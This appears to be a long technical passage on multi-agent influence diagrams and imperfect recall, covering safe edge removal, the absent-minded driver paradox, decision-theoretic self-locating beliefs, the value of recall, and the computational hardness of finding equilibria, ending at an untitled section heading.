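Some information edges only make a game bigger. Removing a two-valued observation from a decision halves its number of contexts, which reduces the number of pure decision rules to the square root of what it was. Milch and Koller call removing an edge *safe* if every equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original.

We can also use d-separation to test a single edge X → D. If X is d-separated from the utility nodes of D's owner that are downstream of D, given D and its other parents, then seeing X can't help the owner. In the *Tree Killer* example, Bob can't see whether Alice poisoned the tree. Adding an edge that let him see it wouldn't help him, because the sickness he already sees blocks the path from the poison to the tree's survival.

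The film star and the robot both see which restaurant has the prettier sign, and neither of their information edges passes the test when checked separately. If the robot chooses by the sign, the star can use the sign to predict where the robot will be, so the path from the sign through the robot's decision to the star's payoff is open. The same is true with the roles reversed. It is still safe to delete both edges together, because once neither agent uses the sign, neither can learn anything from it.

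When each agent has only one decision, the check can cover any group of edges by deleting them all and then running the d-separation test for each one on the remaining graph. If every edge passes, an agent in any equilibrium of the smaller game gains nothing from getting its deleted observations back. The other agents aren't using their deleted observations, so the restored ones don't change the value of any of the agent's actions.

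Any equilibrium we find after a safe removal is also an equilibrium of the original game, but the removal can lose other equilibria. For example, the two drivers at the one-lane bridge might each see a private instruction to go or give way, generated by a chance node in the game. The instructions don't affect anyone's payoff directly, so deleting both information edges passes the test. But this loses the equilibrium in which both drivers obey, which has a higher combined payoff (10) than any equilibrium without instructions. If they end up in the mixed equilibrium instead, both are worse off. Removing the edges therefore makes sense for someone who needs one equilibrium quickly, but not for someone who wants the best equilibrium or all of them.

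Trimming can also reduce perfect recall to sufficient recall. If Bob remembered his morning game with Alice while playing Carol, he would have perfect recall. But nothing from the morning affects the afternoon's payoff, so deleting the edges that represent this memory is safe and leaves him with only sufficient recall.

### No cycles at all

Fox and colleagues define a stronger condition, *sufficient information*, which a MAID satisfies if the relevance graph of all the agents' decision rules together has no cycle. They prove that every such MAID has a Nash equilibrium in pure policies.

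Every component is then a single decision. We solve the decisions in the order of the arrows, choosing a best action in every context, including those that may never occur. Each choice is made by one agent at one decision, with everything relevant already settled, so a best action always exists and the agent does not need to randomise.

A game has sufficient information if every agent sees all earlier moves and everything the earlier agents saw, but it can also have sufficient information when much is hidden. Fox and colleagues' example is the taxi whose price depends on a quota that the passenger can't see. The passenger's payoff depends only on the price and on whether they accept, so they can decide which prices to accept without considering how the taxi sets them. The taxi can then choose a price knowing how the passenger will respond. In the game tree, by contrast, no part can be solved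 separately first, because the passenger can't tell whether the quota has been met.

Many games without sufficient information also have pure equilibria. The relevance graph of the job-market game has a cycle between worker and firm, but the game has a pure equilibrium in which everybody studies. Ordinary matching pennies has the same cycle and no pure equilibrium, so when the graph has a cycle, whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on the payoffs.

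## Absentmindedness

An absent-minded agent, unlike a forgetful one, cannot tell whether it has already made the decision it faces, so it has to use the same decision rule each time.

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man in a bar plans his drive home. He needs to leave the highway at the second exit, which gives him a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and if he passes both exits he has to spend the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this when he plans, and he cannot use notes or other memory aids.

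In a game tree, absentmindedness means that a single path passes through the same information set more than once. It can have causes other than poor memory. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver might picture every junction perfectly and still fail to work out that the current one is the seventeenth. An organisation is in a similar position if it gives the same simple instruction to agents who act one after another.

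### What the driver can achieve

Suppose the driver continues with probability p at any junction. He takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so

EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the best p is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. The table compares this with his other options.

| Policy | First exit | Second exit | Motel | Expected payoff |
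|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules: continue, then exit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| One rule: always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One rule: always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed: toss a coin in the bar between the two pure rules | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Behavioural: continue with probability 2/3 at each junction | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

The driver would get 4 if he could tell the junctions apart, so dropping a pebble into the ashtray at the first one would raise his expected payoff by 8/3.

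Neither kind of random policy can replace the other. A mixed policy selects "always exit" or "always continue" for the whole trip, so it never gets the driver home and earns at most 1. A behavioural policy gets him home when he draws "continue" at the first exit and "exit" at the second. But it cannot reproduce the coin toss in the bar, which leads to the first exit half the time and the motel half the time. It would never take the second exit only if p were 0 or 1, and then the outcome would be certain. The earlier method of turning a behavioural policy into a mixed one fails because it draws one action per context, and the driver meets the same context twice.

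Only an absent-minded agent can gain by randomising against fixed opponents, a result that Piccione and Rubinstein credit to Isbell (1957). They also show that whenever a decision tree contains absent-mindedness, some payoffs make randomising worthwhile. One such payoff function assigns 1 to a single course of play in which the agent acts differently on two visits to the same information set, and 0 to every other course. Any policy that gives every action positive probability will sometimes produce that course, which no pure policy can do.

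### Drawing the driver as a MAID

The usual conversion from a tree to a MAID gives one decision node for each information set. The driver has one information set, so he would get one node, D. But his choice at the first junction determines whether he reaches the second, so D would need an edge to itself, which an acyclic graph does not allow. D would also take only one value in each play, so it could not represent the driver continuing at the first junction and exiting at the second.

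Using two nodes, D₁ and D₂, removes the cycle. But each node in an ordinary MAID has its own decision rule, so this graph describes a driver who knows which junction he is at and could earn 4 by choosing "continue" at D₁ and "exit" at D₂.

The conversion in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* keeps a single decision node D and adds a chance node for each time the driver faces the decision. X₁ is his action at the first junction and X₂ is his action at the second. D has an edge to both, and the payoff depends directly on X₁ and X₂ instead of D. X₁ also has an edge to X₂, because he reaches the second junction only if he continues at the first.

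For this to work, the value of D has to be a probability of continuing, not an action. If D could only be "continue" or "exit" and both chance nodes copied it, the driver would never get home. D can take only finitely many values, like the node that held the leader's rule in Bagwell's game. If those values are 0, 1/2 and 1, the driver's best expected payoff is 5/4. If they include 2/3, it is 4/3, the highest possible.

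Fox and colleagues keep D₁ and D₂ and change only the mechanised graph, where a single decision-rule node, Π, has an edge to each. The driver draws independently from this rule at each junction, so he can continue at one and exit at the other, but he cannot plan to do so. Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same actions and the same possible contexts. Under perfect recall, a later decision always has more parents than an earlier one, so perfect recall rules out absent-mindedness.

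For a mixed policy, the correlation node C takes the value "always exit" or "always continue", and the only random draw happens in the bar.

The shared node adds one fact to the plain graph, that the two rules have to be the same. The driver can choose any probability of continuing, and the ordinary nodes and edges stay as they were. The extra chance nodes represent the difference between choosing a policy and carrying it out on a particular occasion. X₂ can also have a value for "never got there", whereas in the graph with a shared node, D₂ takes a value even when the driver has already left the highway, and the payoff ignores it. That graph gives the correct expected utilities, but it does not show how many junctions he reaches, and he needs that number to work out where he probably is.

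### An absent-minded opponent

A shared rule can also leave a game without an equilibrium in behavioural policies. In an example from Fox and colleagues, Alice and Bob play matching pennies with coins that start heads up. Bob can keep his coin heads up or turn it over. If he keeps it, he later sees heads, cannot remember whether he has already decided, and decides again. If he then turns it over, he loses 2 to Alice. Otherwise Alice wins 1 from Bob if the coins match, and he wins 1 from her if they don't.

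Suppose Bob keeps his coin with probability p each time. He ends with tails with probability 1 − p and with heads with probability p², and he incurs the penalty with probability p(1 − p). Alice can choose the side that is best for her given p, so Bob does best to make heads and tails equally likely, which requires p to be about 0.62. He then incurs the penalty 24% of the time, and the highest expected payoff he can guarantee is about −0.47.

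However, Alice cannot hold Bob below 0, because for any policy she chooses, at least one of "always keep" and "always turn" gives him 0 or more. The gap between −0.47 and 0 rules out an equilibrium, just as a gap did in forgetful Bob's game.

### Changing the plan on the road

Piccione and Rubinstein called their example a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan as soon as he starts to carry it out.

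Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. In the bar, his best plan is to continue at every junction, which is worth 1. When he reaches a junction, he reasons that under this plan he will pass both, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting would give him 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2, so he wants to exit. But if his plan is to exit, he must be at the first junction, where he should continue.

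He learned nothing on the way that could explain the change, because he was already certain in the bar that he would reach a junction. His preferences are also the same.

Randomising does not remove the problem. Under the plan with p = 2/3, he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Of every five junctions he reaches, three are therefore first junctions, so he believes that he is at the first one with probability 3/5. If he now considers a new probability p for the rest of the drive, his expected payoff is

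3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The first bracket is the value of the whole trip, and the second is the value of a trip that starts at the second junction. The total is 1.6 at p = 2/3 and has a maximum of 1.8 at p = 1/3, so the driver seems to gain by exiting more often than he planned. But if he continues with probability 1/3 at every junction, he earns only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 on average.

He would revise this plan too. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 should believe that he is at the first junction with probability 3/4. Repeating the calculation, with the belief updated each time, gives continuation probabilities of 1/2, then 5/12, and so on, converging to 4/9. This is the only policy that he never wants to revise in this way, and Piccione and Rubinstein call it *time consistent*. It earns 32/27 on average, or about 1.19, which is less than his original plan earns.

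Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, show that a probability can change without new information, so such a change is not in itself a reason to blame the belief of 3/5. A passenger rides in a car that exits at each junction with probability 1/2, and he cannot tell the junctions apart. At the start, the probability that the car passes both is 1/4. At a junction, he believes he is at the first with probability 2/3 and at the second with probability 1/3, so his probability that the car passes both is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

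Suppose the passenger can buy a lottery ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both junctions. A ticket bought at the start loses him $5 on average, while one bought at a junction gains him $3.33. If he buys one at every junction, he makes $5 per trip on average, because he buys two tickets on the trips that reach the second junction, including all the winning ones, and only one on the trips that end at the first. His beliefs at a junction are the right ones for deciding whether to buy a ticket at every junction, which is a different bet from buying one ticket before leaving.

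### Controlling only the present action

The trouble may also come from assuming that the driver can choose a new policy for the rest of the trip. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that a careful analysis leaves no paradox. At a junction, the driver controls only what he does there, and he should expect to act at the other junction according to the policy he is considering.

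Suppose that policy is to continue with probability 2/3. He believes he is at the first junction with probability 3/5.

- If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, an average of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- If he continues now from the first junction, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. The average is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

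The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. The plan that is best in the bar is also *action-optimal*, meaning that at the junction it is a best response to itself.

The same calculation for any p shows why the two agree. The driver makes 1 + p visits to a junction per trip on average, so he believes that he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + p). Continuing is then better than exiting by

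(4 − 6p) ÷ (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of his expected utility with respect to the bar, and the denominator is the average number of visits. At the best plan the slope is 0, so he gains nothing from either action. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove the general version for single-player games in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. They show that the slope of planned utility with respect to an action's probability equals the expected number of visits times the action's expected utility on a single visit.

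A bad plan can also pass the test, because the test covers only small changes. Suppose the first exit on a road is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. A driver who always exits believes that he is at the first junction. If he continued just this once, he would expect to exit at the next junction and get 0, so he exits and gets 1. "Always exit" is therefore action-optimal, although "always continue" would earn him 2. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) makes a similar point with a person who wakes three times. She can choose the best action each time and still do badly overall, even when nobody disputes what she should believe on waking.

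An action-optimal policy may also fail to exist if the agent cannot randomise. On the original road, a driver restricted to pure rules has no action-optimal policy, because whether he expects to exit or to continue, he would rather do the other.

Others resolved the paradox by changing what the driver is or when he can reconsider. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa argues that modellers can and should describe every problem so that no path meets an information set twice. He treats the driver as two agents, either of whom may act first. Their game has a symmetric equilibrium in which both continue with probability 2/3, and another in which one always exits and the other always continues. In the second equilibrium, the driver gets home when the agent who continues acts first, which happens half the time, so the expected payoff is 2. A single driver cannot carry out this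 plan, so two agents are not quite equivalent to one absent-minded person.

In Halpern's version, the driver can reconsider only at the first junction, so he assigns probability 1 to being there, and recalculating gives 2/3 again. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, found this hard to accept. A driver who wants to change his plan might infer that this is his first chance to change it, but a driver who is happy with his plan could be at either junction.

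Piccione and Rubinstein replied to Aumann and colleagues that it is plausible to assume the driver controls only his present action, but that other assumptions are plausible too. A driver who expects to face the same situation again could reasonably treat his current decision as a guide to what he will do then. They had no firm view of how to resolve the paradox, though they thought it obvious that the driver should commit to the best plan if he can.

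In a MAID with a shared decision-rule node, the driver faces the same problem as in the bar. The node takes one value for the whole trip, and expected utility depends only on that value, so the optimal value is 2/3. A modeller who also wants to describe the driver's reasoning at a junction has to specify what the driver believes there and what he thinks he controls.

Whether the best plan at the bar is also optimal on the road also depends on what the driver knows at each junction. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* considers variants in which the driver's information sets do not partition his decision points. He might know that he is at the first junction when he is there, but be unable to rule it out when he is at the second. Board constructs a case of this kind in which the best plan is not action-optimal.

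### Beliefs and decision theories

Later work treats the driver's beliefs and his view of what he controls as separate choices, and examines which combinations of the two support the best plan. The beliefs are *self-locating* because they concern where the agent is in a course of play, as well as which course is happening.

The best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a coin while Beauty sleeps. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how probable is heads? *Thirders* say 1/3, because on average one waking in three follows heads. *Halfers* say 1/2, because she was certain to wake and so has learned nothing. The driver's 3/5 is a thirder's belief, since it counts visits to junctions. A halfer would give each course of play the same probability it had when the driver was in the bar.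 Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a belief of this kind, which divides the probability of each course equally among the junctions it passes. Under the best plan, the probability of being at the first junction is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

The two views of control come from rival theories of rational choice. Under *causal decision theory*, the driver's choice affects only what he does at the current junction, as Aumann and colleagues assume. Under *evidential decision theory*, his choice is also evidence of what he does at the other junction, so he evaluates it as a policy for both.

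For each combination, the table gives the policy that the driver would not want to change. It also includes the intermediate assumption behind the paradox, that he controls the current junction and any later one.

| What the driver thinks he is choosing | How he forms beliefs | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present action | Thirder | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| The present action | Halfer | 0.74 | 1.32 |
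| His action at every junction | Halfer | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| His action at every junction | Thirder | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| The present action and any later one | Thirder | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| The present action and any later one | Halfer | 1/2 | 1.25 |

Thirding gives the best plan with causal decision theory, and halving gives it with evidential decision theory. The other combinations overcount or undercount repeated visits. An evidential thirder maximises (8p − 6p²) ÷ (1 + p), which is twice the planned payoff divided by the expected number of visits. The payoff is doubled because every trip with a nonzero payoff passes two junctions, and he counts the payoff at each.

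A bet on Sleeping Beauty's coin shows the opposite error. Suppose that at each waking she can take a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who treats each waking separately expects to gain 5 cents and accepts every time. She then wins $1.10 after heads but loses $2 after tails, an average loss of 45 cents. Piccione and Rubinstein used a similar bet to argue against the halfer's belief, but the argument works only against someone who ignores that she will accept twice after tails. A halfer who chooses a single policy for all wakings counts the $2 loss and declines.

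Evidential halfers and causal thirders are not guaranteed to find the best plan in every game. Tewolde and colleagues show that the best plan is always an equilibrium for an evidential halfer, and that every equilibrium for an evidential halfer is also one for a causal thirder. But an evidential halfer's equilibrium may not be the best plan, and a causal thirder's equilibrium may not be one for an evidential halfer.

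The paper's example has an absent-minded decision with actions L, C and R and another decision with actions X and Y. The player gets 5 for L, then R, then X, gets 1 for R followed directly by Y, and gets nothing otherwise. A causal thirder can get stuck on C and X, which is worth 0, because changing a single action never produces a payoff. An evidential halfer avoids this because she considers tossing a coin between L and R at every visit. But she can get stuck on R and Y, which is worth 1, because she would have to change both decisions together to improve. The best plan is to toss the coin at every visit and then choose X, for an expected payoff of 5/4.

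In the LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver doesn't just recall or recompute the best plan at each junction and follow it. This is the approach of *updateless decision theory*, which selects a whole policy from the driver's point of view at the bar and never uses the probability of being at the first junction. Wei Dai acknowledges a drawback in the discussion, which is that this approach leaves open what the driver should believe about his location.

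The same ideas extend to agents whose choices someone else predicts. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the suggestion that the predictor might simulate the agent. The agent then cannot tell whether it is the real one or the simulation, just as the driver cannot tell which junction he is at. If it gives each possibility probability 1/2, taking only the closed box raises its expected payoff by 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500, even for a causal decision theorist.

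In a second version, the predictor is right only 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, then either simulates the agent or fills the box at random. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being in the simulation, so it calculates that taking one box is better by about $332,667. The agent makes 1.5 choices on average, and 1.5 times this figure is $499,000, which is the advantage of planning to take one box ($750,000 against $251,000). The absentminded driver problem has the same relation between a single visit and the whole plan.

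Cooper and colleagues then consider predictions that are more complicated functions of the agent's policy. If the function is differentiable, they can always define self-locating beliefs for which the best plan satisfies a causal decision theorist. If the function jumps, so that a tiny change in the agent's probabilities causes a large change in the prediction, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs will do this.

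### Stationary policies in Markov games

Shared rules are common in models where no agent forgets anything. In a Markov game, each step's payoffs and next state depend on the current state and the agents' actions. The tables for payoffs and state changes are the same at every step, so the steps share parents for these tables in the mechanised graph.

Leaving out the edges from earlier states makes an agent's policy *memoryless*. Modellers often also require the policy to be *stationary*, meaning that the agent uses the same rule at every step. A memoryless agent with a separate rule for each step is forgetful but not absent-minded. If the policy is also stationary, all the agent's decisions share one decision-rule node, so Fox and colleagues classify the agent as absent-minded, even if it knows what step it is.

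The restriction can have the same effects as the driver's confusion. Suppose a crew fishes a lake for two seasons. Fishing lightly earns 3 and preserves the stock. Fishing hard earns 5 and destroys it, so that a later season earns nothing. The best plan is to fish lightly in the first season and hard in the second, for a total of 8. A stationary policy has to treat a full lake in the same way both times. Fishing lightly twice earns 6, and fishing hard at the first opportunity earns 5. If the crew fishes hard with probability c whenever the lake is full, it earns

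5c + (1 − c)(3 + 5c + 3(1 − c)) = 6 + c − 2c²

This is largest at c = 1/4, where it equals 6.125. As in the highway example, randomising at each visit beats both pure rules, but it does far worse than a strategy that could act differently on the two occasions.

The crew could avoid the loss if the state included the season as well as the stock. "Full lake, first season" and "full lake, second season" would then be different contexts, and a stationary policy could choose a different action in each. The decisions would still share a decision-rule node, but no context would occur twice in one play, so the sharing would not constrain the crew.

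With several agents, shared rules can also affect whether an equilibrium exists. Fox and colleagues note that some infinitely long Markov games have no equilibrium in memoryless stationary policies, and attribute this to absent-mindedness, since an equilibrium is guaranteed if agents can change their rule from step to step. But Fink proved in 1964 that a stationary equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the agents discount future payoffs at a constant rate. Under these conditions, if the other agents' policies are stationary, an action's value in a given state is the same each time the state recurs, so any mixture of two best actions is also best.

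## The cost of lost recall and the difficulty of computing good play

The fishing crew earns at most 6.125 if it has to use one rule in both seasons, and 8 if it can treat them differently. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures this kind of difference with the *value of recall*, which is an agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it, in games with no negative payoffs.

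Restoring recall keeps the game tree and its payoffs but splits the agent's information sets, so that two nodes stay together only if the agent saw and did the same things on the way to both. The agent regains what it once knew and learns nothing else. In a MAID, this means adding edges into each decision from the agent's earlier decisions and their parents, and giving every decision its own rule.

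| Agent | Best payoff without recall | With perfect recall | Value of recall | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop manager who forgets the weather | 12 | 14 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Fishing crew with one rule | 6.125 | 8 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| Absent-minded driver | 1.33 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The upper bounds come from theorems explained below.

Adding 1 to each of the driver's payoffs doesn't change his problem, but it lowers his value of recall from 3 to 15/7, or about 2.1. The ratio also depends on the order of moves in the tree. A manager who sees neither the weather nor the window in the afternoon earns 9. Perfect recall raises this to 14 if the price decision comes last in the tree. If the price decision comes first, which the MAID also allows, the manager has forgotten nothing useful and still earns 9.

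A game with several agents may have many equilibria or none, as in forgetful Bob's game. Berker and colleagues therefore define the measure separately for the best and worst equilibria, and also for the weaker equilibria of the evidential halfer and the causal thirder.

### How much an agent can lose

Berker and colleagues prove that recall does not increase the payoff of a single agent who plays optimally, unless the agent is absent-minded or the game involves chance. Without either, the agent's pure policy determines everything that will happen, so the agent learns nothing during play that it would need to remember.

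If there is chance but no absentmindedness, the number of endings chance can produce limits the loss. An agent with perfect recall has an optimal pure policy, and its expected payoff is the sum, over the endings that policy can lead to, of each ending's probability times its payoff. An agent without recall can choose the actions on the path to the ending that contributes most to this sum, so it earns at least that contribution. The value of recall is therefore at most the number of endings in the sum. The manager's policy can lead to two endings, one wet and one dry, so the bound is 2.

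The bound is exact in one example, where chance draws one of n symbols and the agent has to copy it twice but forgets everything before the second attempt. The agent succeeds with probability 1/n, whereas it would always succeed with recall.

An absent-minded agent may be unable to guarantee a chosen ending, because the path there may require different actions at the same information set. It has the best chance of reaching that ending if it randomises in the proportions that the path requires. The driver's path home has one "continue" and one "exit", so he continues with probability 1/2 and gets home with probability 1/4. In general, if a path visits an information set n times and takes an action m of those times, that action contributes a factor of (m/n)^m to the probability. We multiply each ending's payoff by the probability of reaching it this way. In a game without chance, the value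 of recall is at most the best payoff divided by the largest of these products.

For the driver, this gives 4 ÷ 1 = 4. The crew can guarantee 6 by fishing lightly twice, so its bound is 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33.

The loss from forgetting can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 1 only if it chooses left in the first half of n rounds and right in the second half, and its memory resets each round. Its best strategy is to toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Over ten rounds, its value of recall is 1,024. For games with both chance and absentmindedness, Berker and colleagues prove a bound that multiplies the two kinds of loss.

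### When memory hurts both players

In Berker and colleagues' example, Alice can trust an investment bot called Bobble or walk out. If she trusts it, there is a free trial, in which Bobble cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it gets access to her money and makes the same choice again. These are the payoffs for one version of the game:

| Course of play | Bobble's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
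| Alice walks out | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bobble defects in the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bobble cooperates, then defects | 3 | 0 |
| Bobble cooperates twice | 2 | 1 |

Suppose Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over, and cooperates with probability p each time. If Alice trusts Bobble, its expected utility is 2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p², which is largest at p = 1, so it always cooperates. Alice's expected utility from trusting Bobble is p² + 0.2(1 − p), which is at least 0.19 for every p, so she always trusts it. Bobble gets 2 and Alice gets 1.

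With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and then take the money. Alice foresees this and walks out, so Bobble gets 0 and Alice gets 0.1. Each version of the game has only one equilibrium outcome, so Bobble's value of recall is 0.

Bobble's forgetfulness worked as a commitment, so regaining its memory would hurt Bobble only if Alice knew about it. If Bobble regained its memory in secret, it would get 3 and Alice would get 0.

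Memory cannot hurt a lone agent that plays optimally, because the agent can ignore what it remembers, but it can hurt an agent that only improves one rule at a time. Recall gives such an agent separate rules for situations it never reaches, and a bad rule for one of those situations can keep the agent from entering it, as with the agent that stopped because it would have chosen "right" after going. Berker and colleagues exclude these cases by considering only limits of policies that use every action.

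### Hardness in MAIDs

Computing the value of recall is difficult because it requires finding good play without recall. Computer scientists sort such problems into classes:

| Class | What the class contains |
|---|---|
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| NP | Yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time |
| coNP | The same, but for a "no" |
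| PP | Questions of whether a random procedure answers "yes" more than half the time |
| NP^PP and coNP^PP | As NP and coNP, but the checker also gets instant answers to PP questions |
| Δ₂ᴾ | Questions in reach of a polynomial-time procedure that gets instant answers to NP questions |
| Σ₂ᴾ | Questions of whether some choice works against every possible reply |
| NEXPTIME | As NP, but the proof and the check can be exponentially long |
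| PPAD | Search problems no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table |

A problem is *hard* for a class if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class. A hard problem is *complete* if it also belongs to the class. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-hard problem.

Fox and colleagues measure a MAID by its number of variables and assume that each variable has few parents, which keeps the tables small. Their results also depend on *treewidth*, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Computing probabilities in a Bayesian network takes time exponential in its treewidth, so it is fast when the treewidth is low.

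| Question | In general | With bounded treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent get more than q against given policies? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this profile a Nash equilibrium? | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete |

To find a best reply, an agent must search through policies and evaluate each one. Low treewidth makes the evaluation fast but doesn't shorten the search. An agent with 20 decisions and four pure rules for each has 4²⁰ policies, about a trillion. An agent that has few decisions with few parents each can try every policy, but evaluating each one still requires computing probabilities in the whole network, and the problem is PP-complete. Fox and colleagues conclude that finding a best reply is generally tractable only when treewidth is low and the agent has few decisions with few parents each.

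Sufficient recall also shortens the search, because the agent can optimise its rules one at a time in the order of the relevance graph, as Lauritzen and Nilsson did for single-agent diagrams. Small tables and low treewidth are then enough to make the search tractable. Evaluation is no easier, though, and checking an equilibrium remains coNP^PP-hard even with sufficient information, where the relevance graph of all the agents' rules has no cycle. In such games, however, a pure equilibrium is easy to compute if every decision has few parents and best replies are easy to compute.

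The hardest problem is deciding whether a behavioural equilibrium exists. One always exists with sufficient recall, but for MAIDs in general the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, and it is NEXPTIME-complete for MAIDs without chance variables. A mixed equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard.

Fox and colleagues state the best-reply question for pure policies, and their equilibrium check relies on it. An agent that is not absent-minded always has a pure best reply, so the restriction doesn't matter for it. But an absent-minded agent may do better by randomising, so a "no" answer would not rule out a better policy.

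### Hardness in game trees

Results for game trees measure size by the number of nodes. A tree can be exponentially larger than the MAID it came from, so a method that is fast relative to the size of the tree may still be slow relative to the size of the MAID.

If both players have perfect recall and one's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time. The usual method is the *sequence form*, which *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces to Romanovskii and von Stengel. It assigns a probability to each sequence of a player's own actions, and expected payoffs are linear in these probabilities. The agent with ten decisions and perfect recall had 699,050 contexts with two actions each, so it needs about 1.4 million probabilities instead of one for each of its 2^699,050 pure policies.

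Without perfect recall, the difficulty of computing good play depends on who forgets and what they forget. The table shows how hard it is to compute the most that player 1 can guarantee with a behavioural policy, based on results collected by Gimbert and colleagues. These results all assume that no player is absent-minded. A-loss recall means forgetting only one's own actions.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Difficulty |
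|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | Perfect recall or A-loss recall | Polynomial time |
| A-loss recall | None | Polynomial time |
| A-loss recall | Perfect recall | NP-hard |
| Any forgetting except absentmindedness | None | NP-complete |

Once player 1's policy is fixed, player 2 has a pure best reply from which it can deduce its own past actions, so player 2's forgetting makes no difference. Player 1's forgetting does matter because, like forgetful Bob, player 1 has to be unpredictable.

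The case where one player has A-loss recall and the other has perfect recall is also at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is smaller than a given whole number. Nobody knows whether that problem is in NP. Square roots appear because the best probabilities can be irrational.

### Forgetting on purpose in poker

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ endpoints, so even a polynomial-time method is impractical on the full tree. Poker programs therefore solve a smaller game, an *abstraction*, that treats similar situations as the same.

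Perfect recall greatly increases the number of situations a poker program must distinguish. Suppose a program sorts its hands into 10 grades in each of four betting rounds. If it remembers every grade, it has 10⁴ = 10,000 grade histories to distinguish in the last round. If it forgets earlier grades, it can instead use those 10,000 categories to describe its current hand much more precisely. Gimbert and colleagues cite several studies in which abstractions with imperfect recall outperformed those with perfect recall, and Berker and colleagues call imperfect-recall abstractions a crucial component of the best poker programs.

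A good policy for the small game may be a poor one for the real game. Berker and colleagues cite 2009 work by Waugh and others in which a more detailed abstraction gave worse play. Carminati and colleagues describe a class of "well-formed" games in which the standard algorithm is safe to use despite imperfect recall, but most games with forgetting are not well-formed.

Choosing what to remember is also hard. Berker and colleagues consider a lone agent that may split only k of its information sets. Finding the splits that most increase its payoff is NP-hard, even with an oracle that instantly gives the best payoff for any proposed set of splits.

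### Rewriting a game so that only actions are forgotten

Gimbert and colleagues' 2025 method for finding an A-loss equivalent of a game relies on the fact that the players' policies contribute a product of action probabilities to the chance of reaching each endpoint. The order of the factors doesn't matter, so we can rearrange the tree without changing anyone's expected payoff, as long as the products stay the same.

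In one example, a die shows 0, 1 or 2, and Alice and Bob, who are on the same team, each choose heads or tails. They win if their choices match when the number is even or differ when it is odd.

- If neither sees anything, the team already has A-loss recall.
- If Alice learns whether the die shows 2 and Bob sees nothing, the team has forgotten Alice's information by Bob's turn. Moving Bob's choice to the start of the tree solves this.
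- If Bob also sees Alice's choice, moving him to the start would take that information away. Instead, he decides in advance how he would answer heads and how he would answer tails. Then the die is rolled and Alice chooses.

The last tree includes Bob's answer to a choice that Alice may not make, and it grows from 8 endpoints to 16 when we merge the results 0 and 1. The team's best chance of winning is 2/3 in all three versions. After a 0 or a 1, the team wins half the time whatever it does, and after a 2 it can always win by matching.

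To test whether reordering is enough, the algorithm looks for an information set that lies on every path, moves it to the front and repeats the search on each branch. This takes time proportional to the number of endpoints. If no such set exists, the method picks an information set and adds it to the paths that lack it. In the worst case, every information set ends up on every path, so 30 sets with two actions each give 2³⁰ endpoints, more than a billion.

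This growth is sometimes unavoidable. Gimbert and colleagues construct games that have on the order of n² endpoints but whose smallest A-loss equivalents have at least on the order of 2ⁿ. Their algorithm finds the smallest equivalent, but they leave open whether finding it is NP-hard.

### Settling for a local optimum

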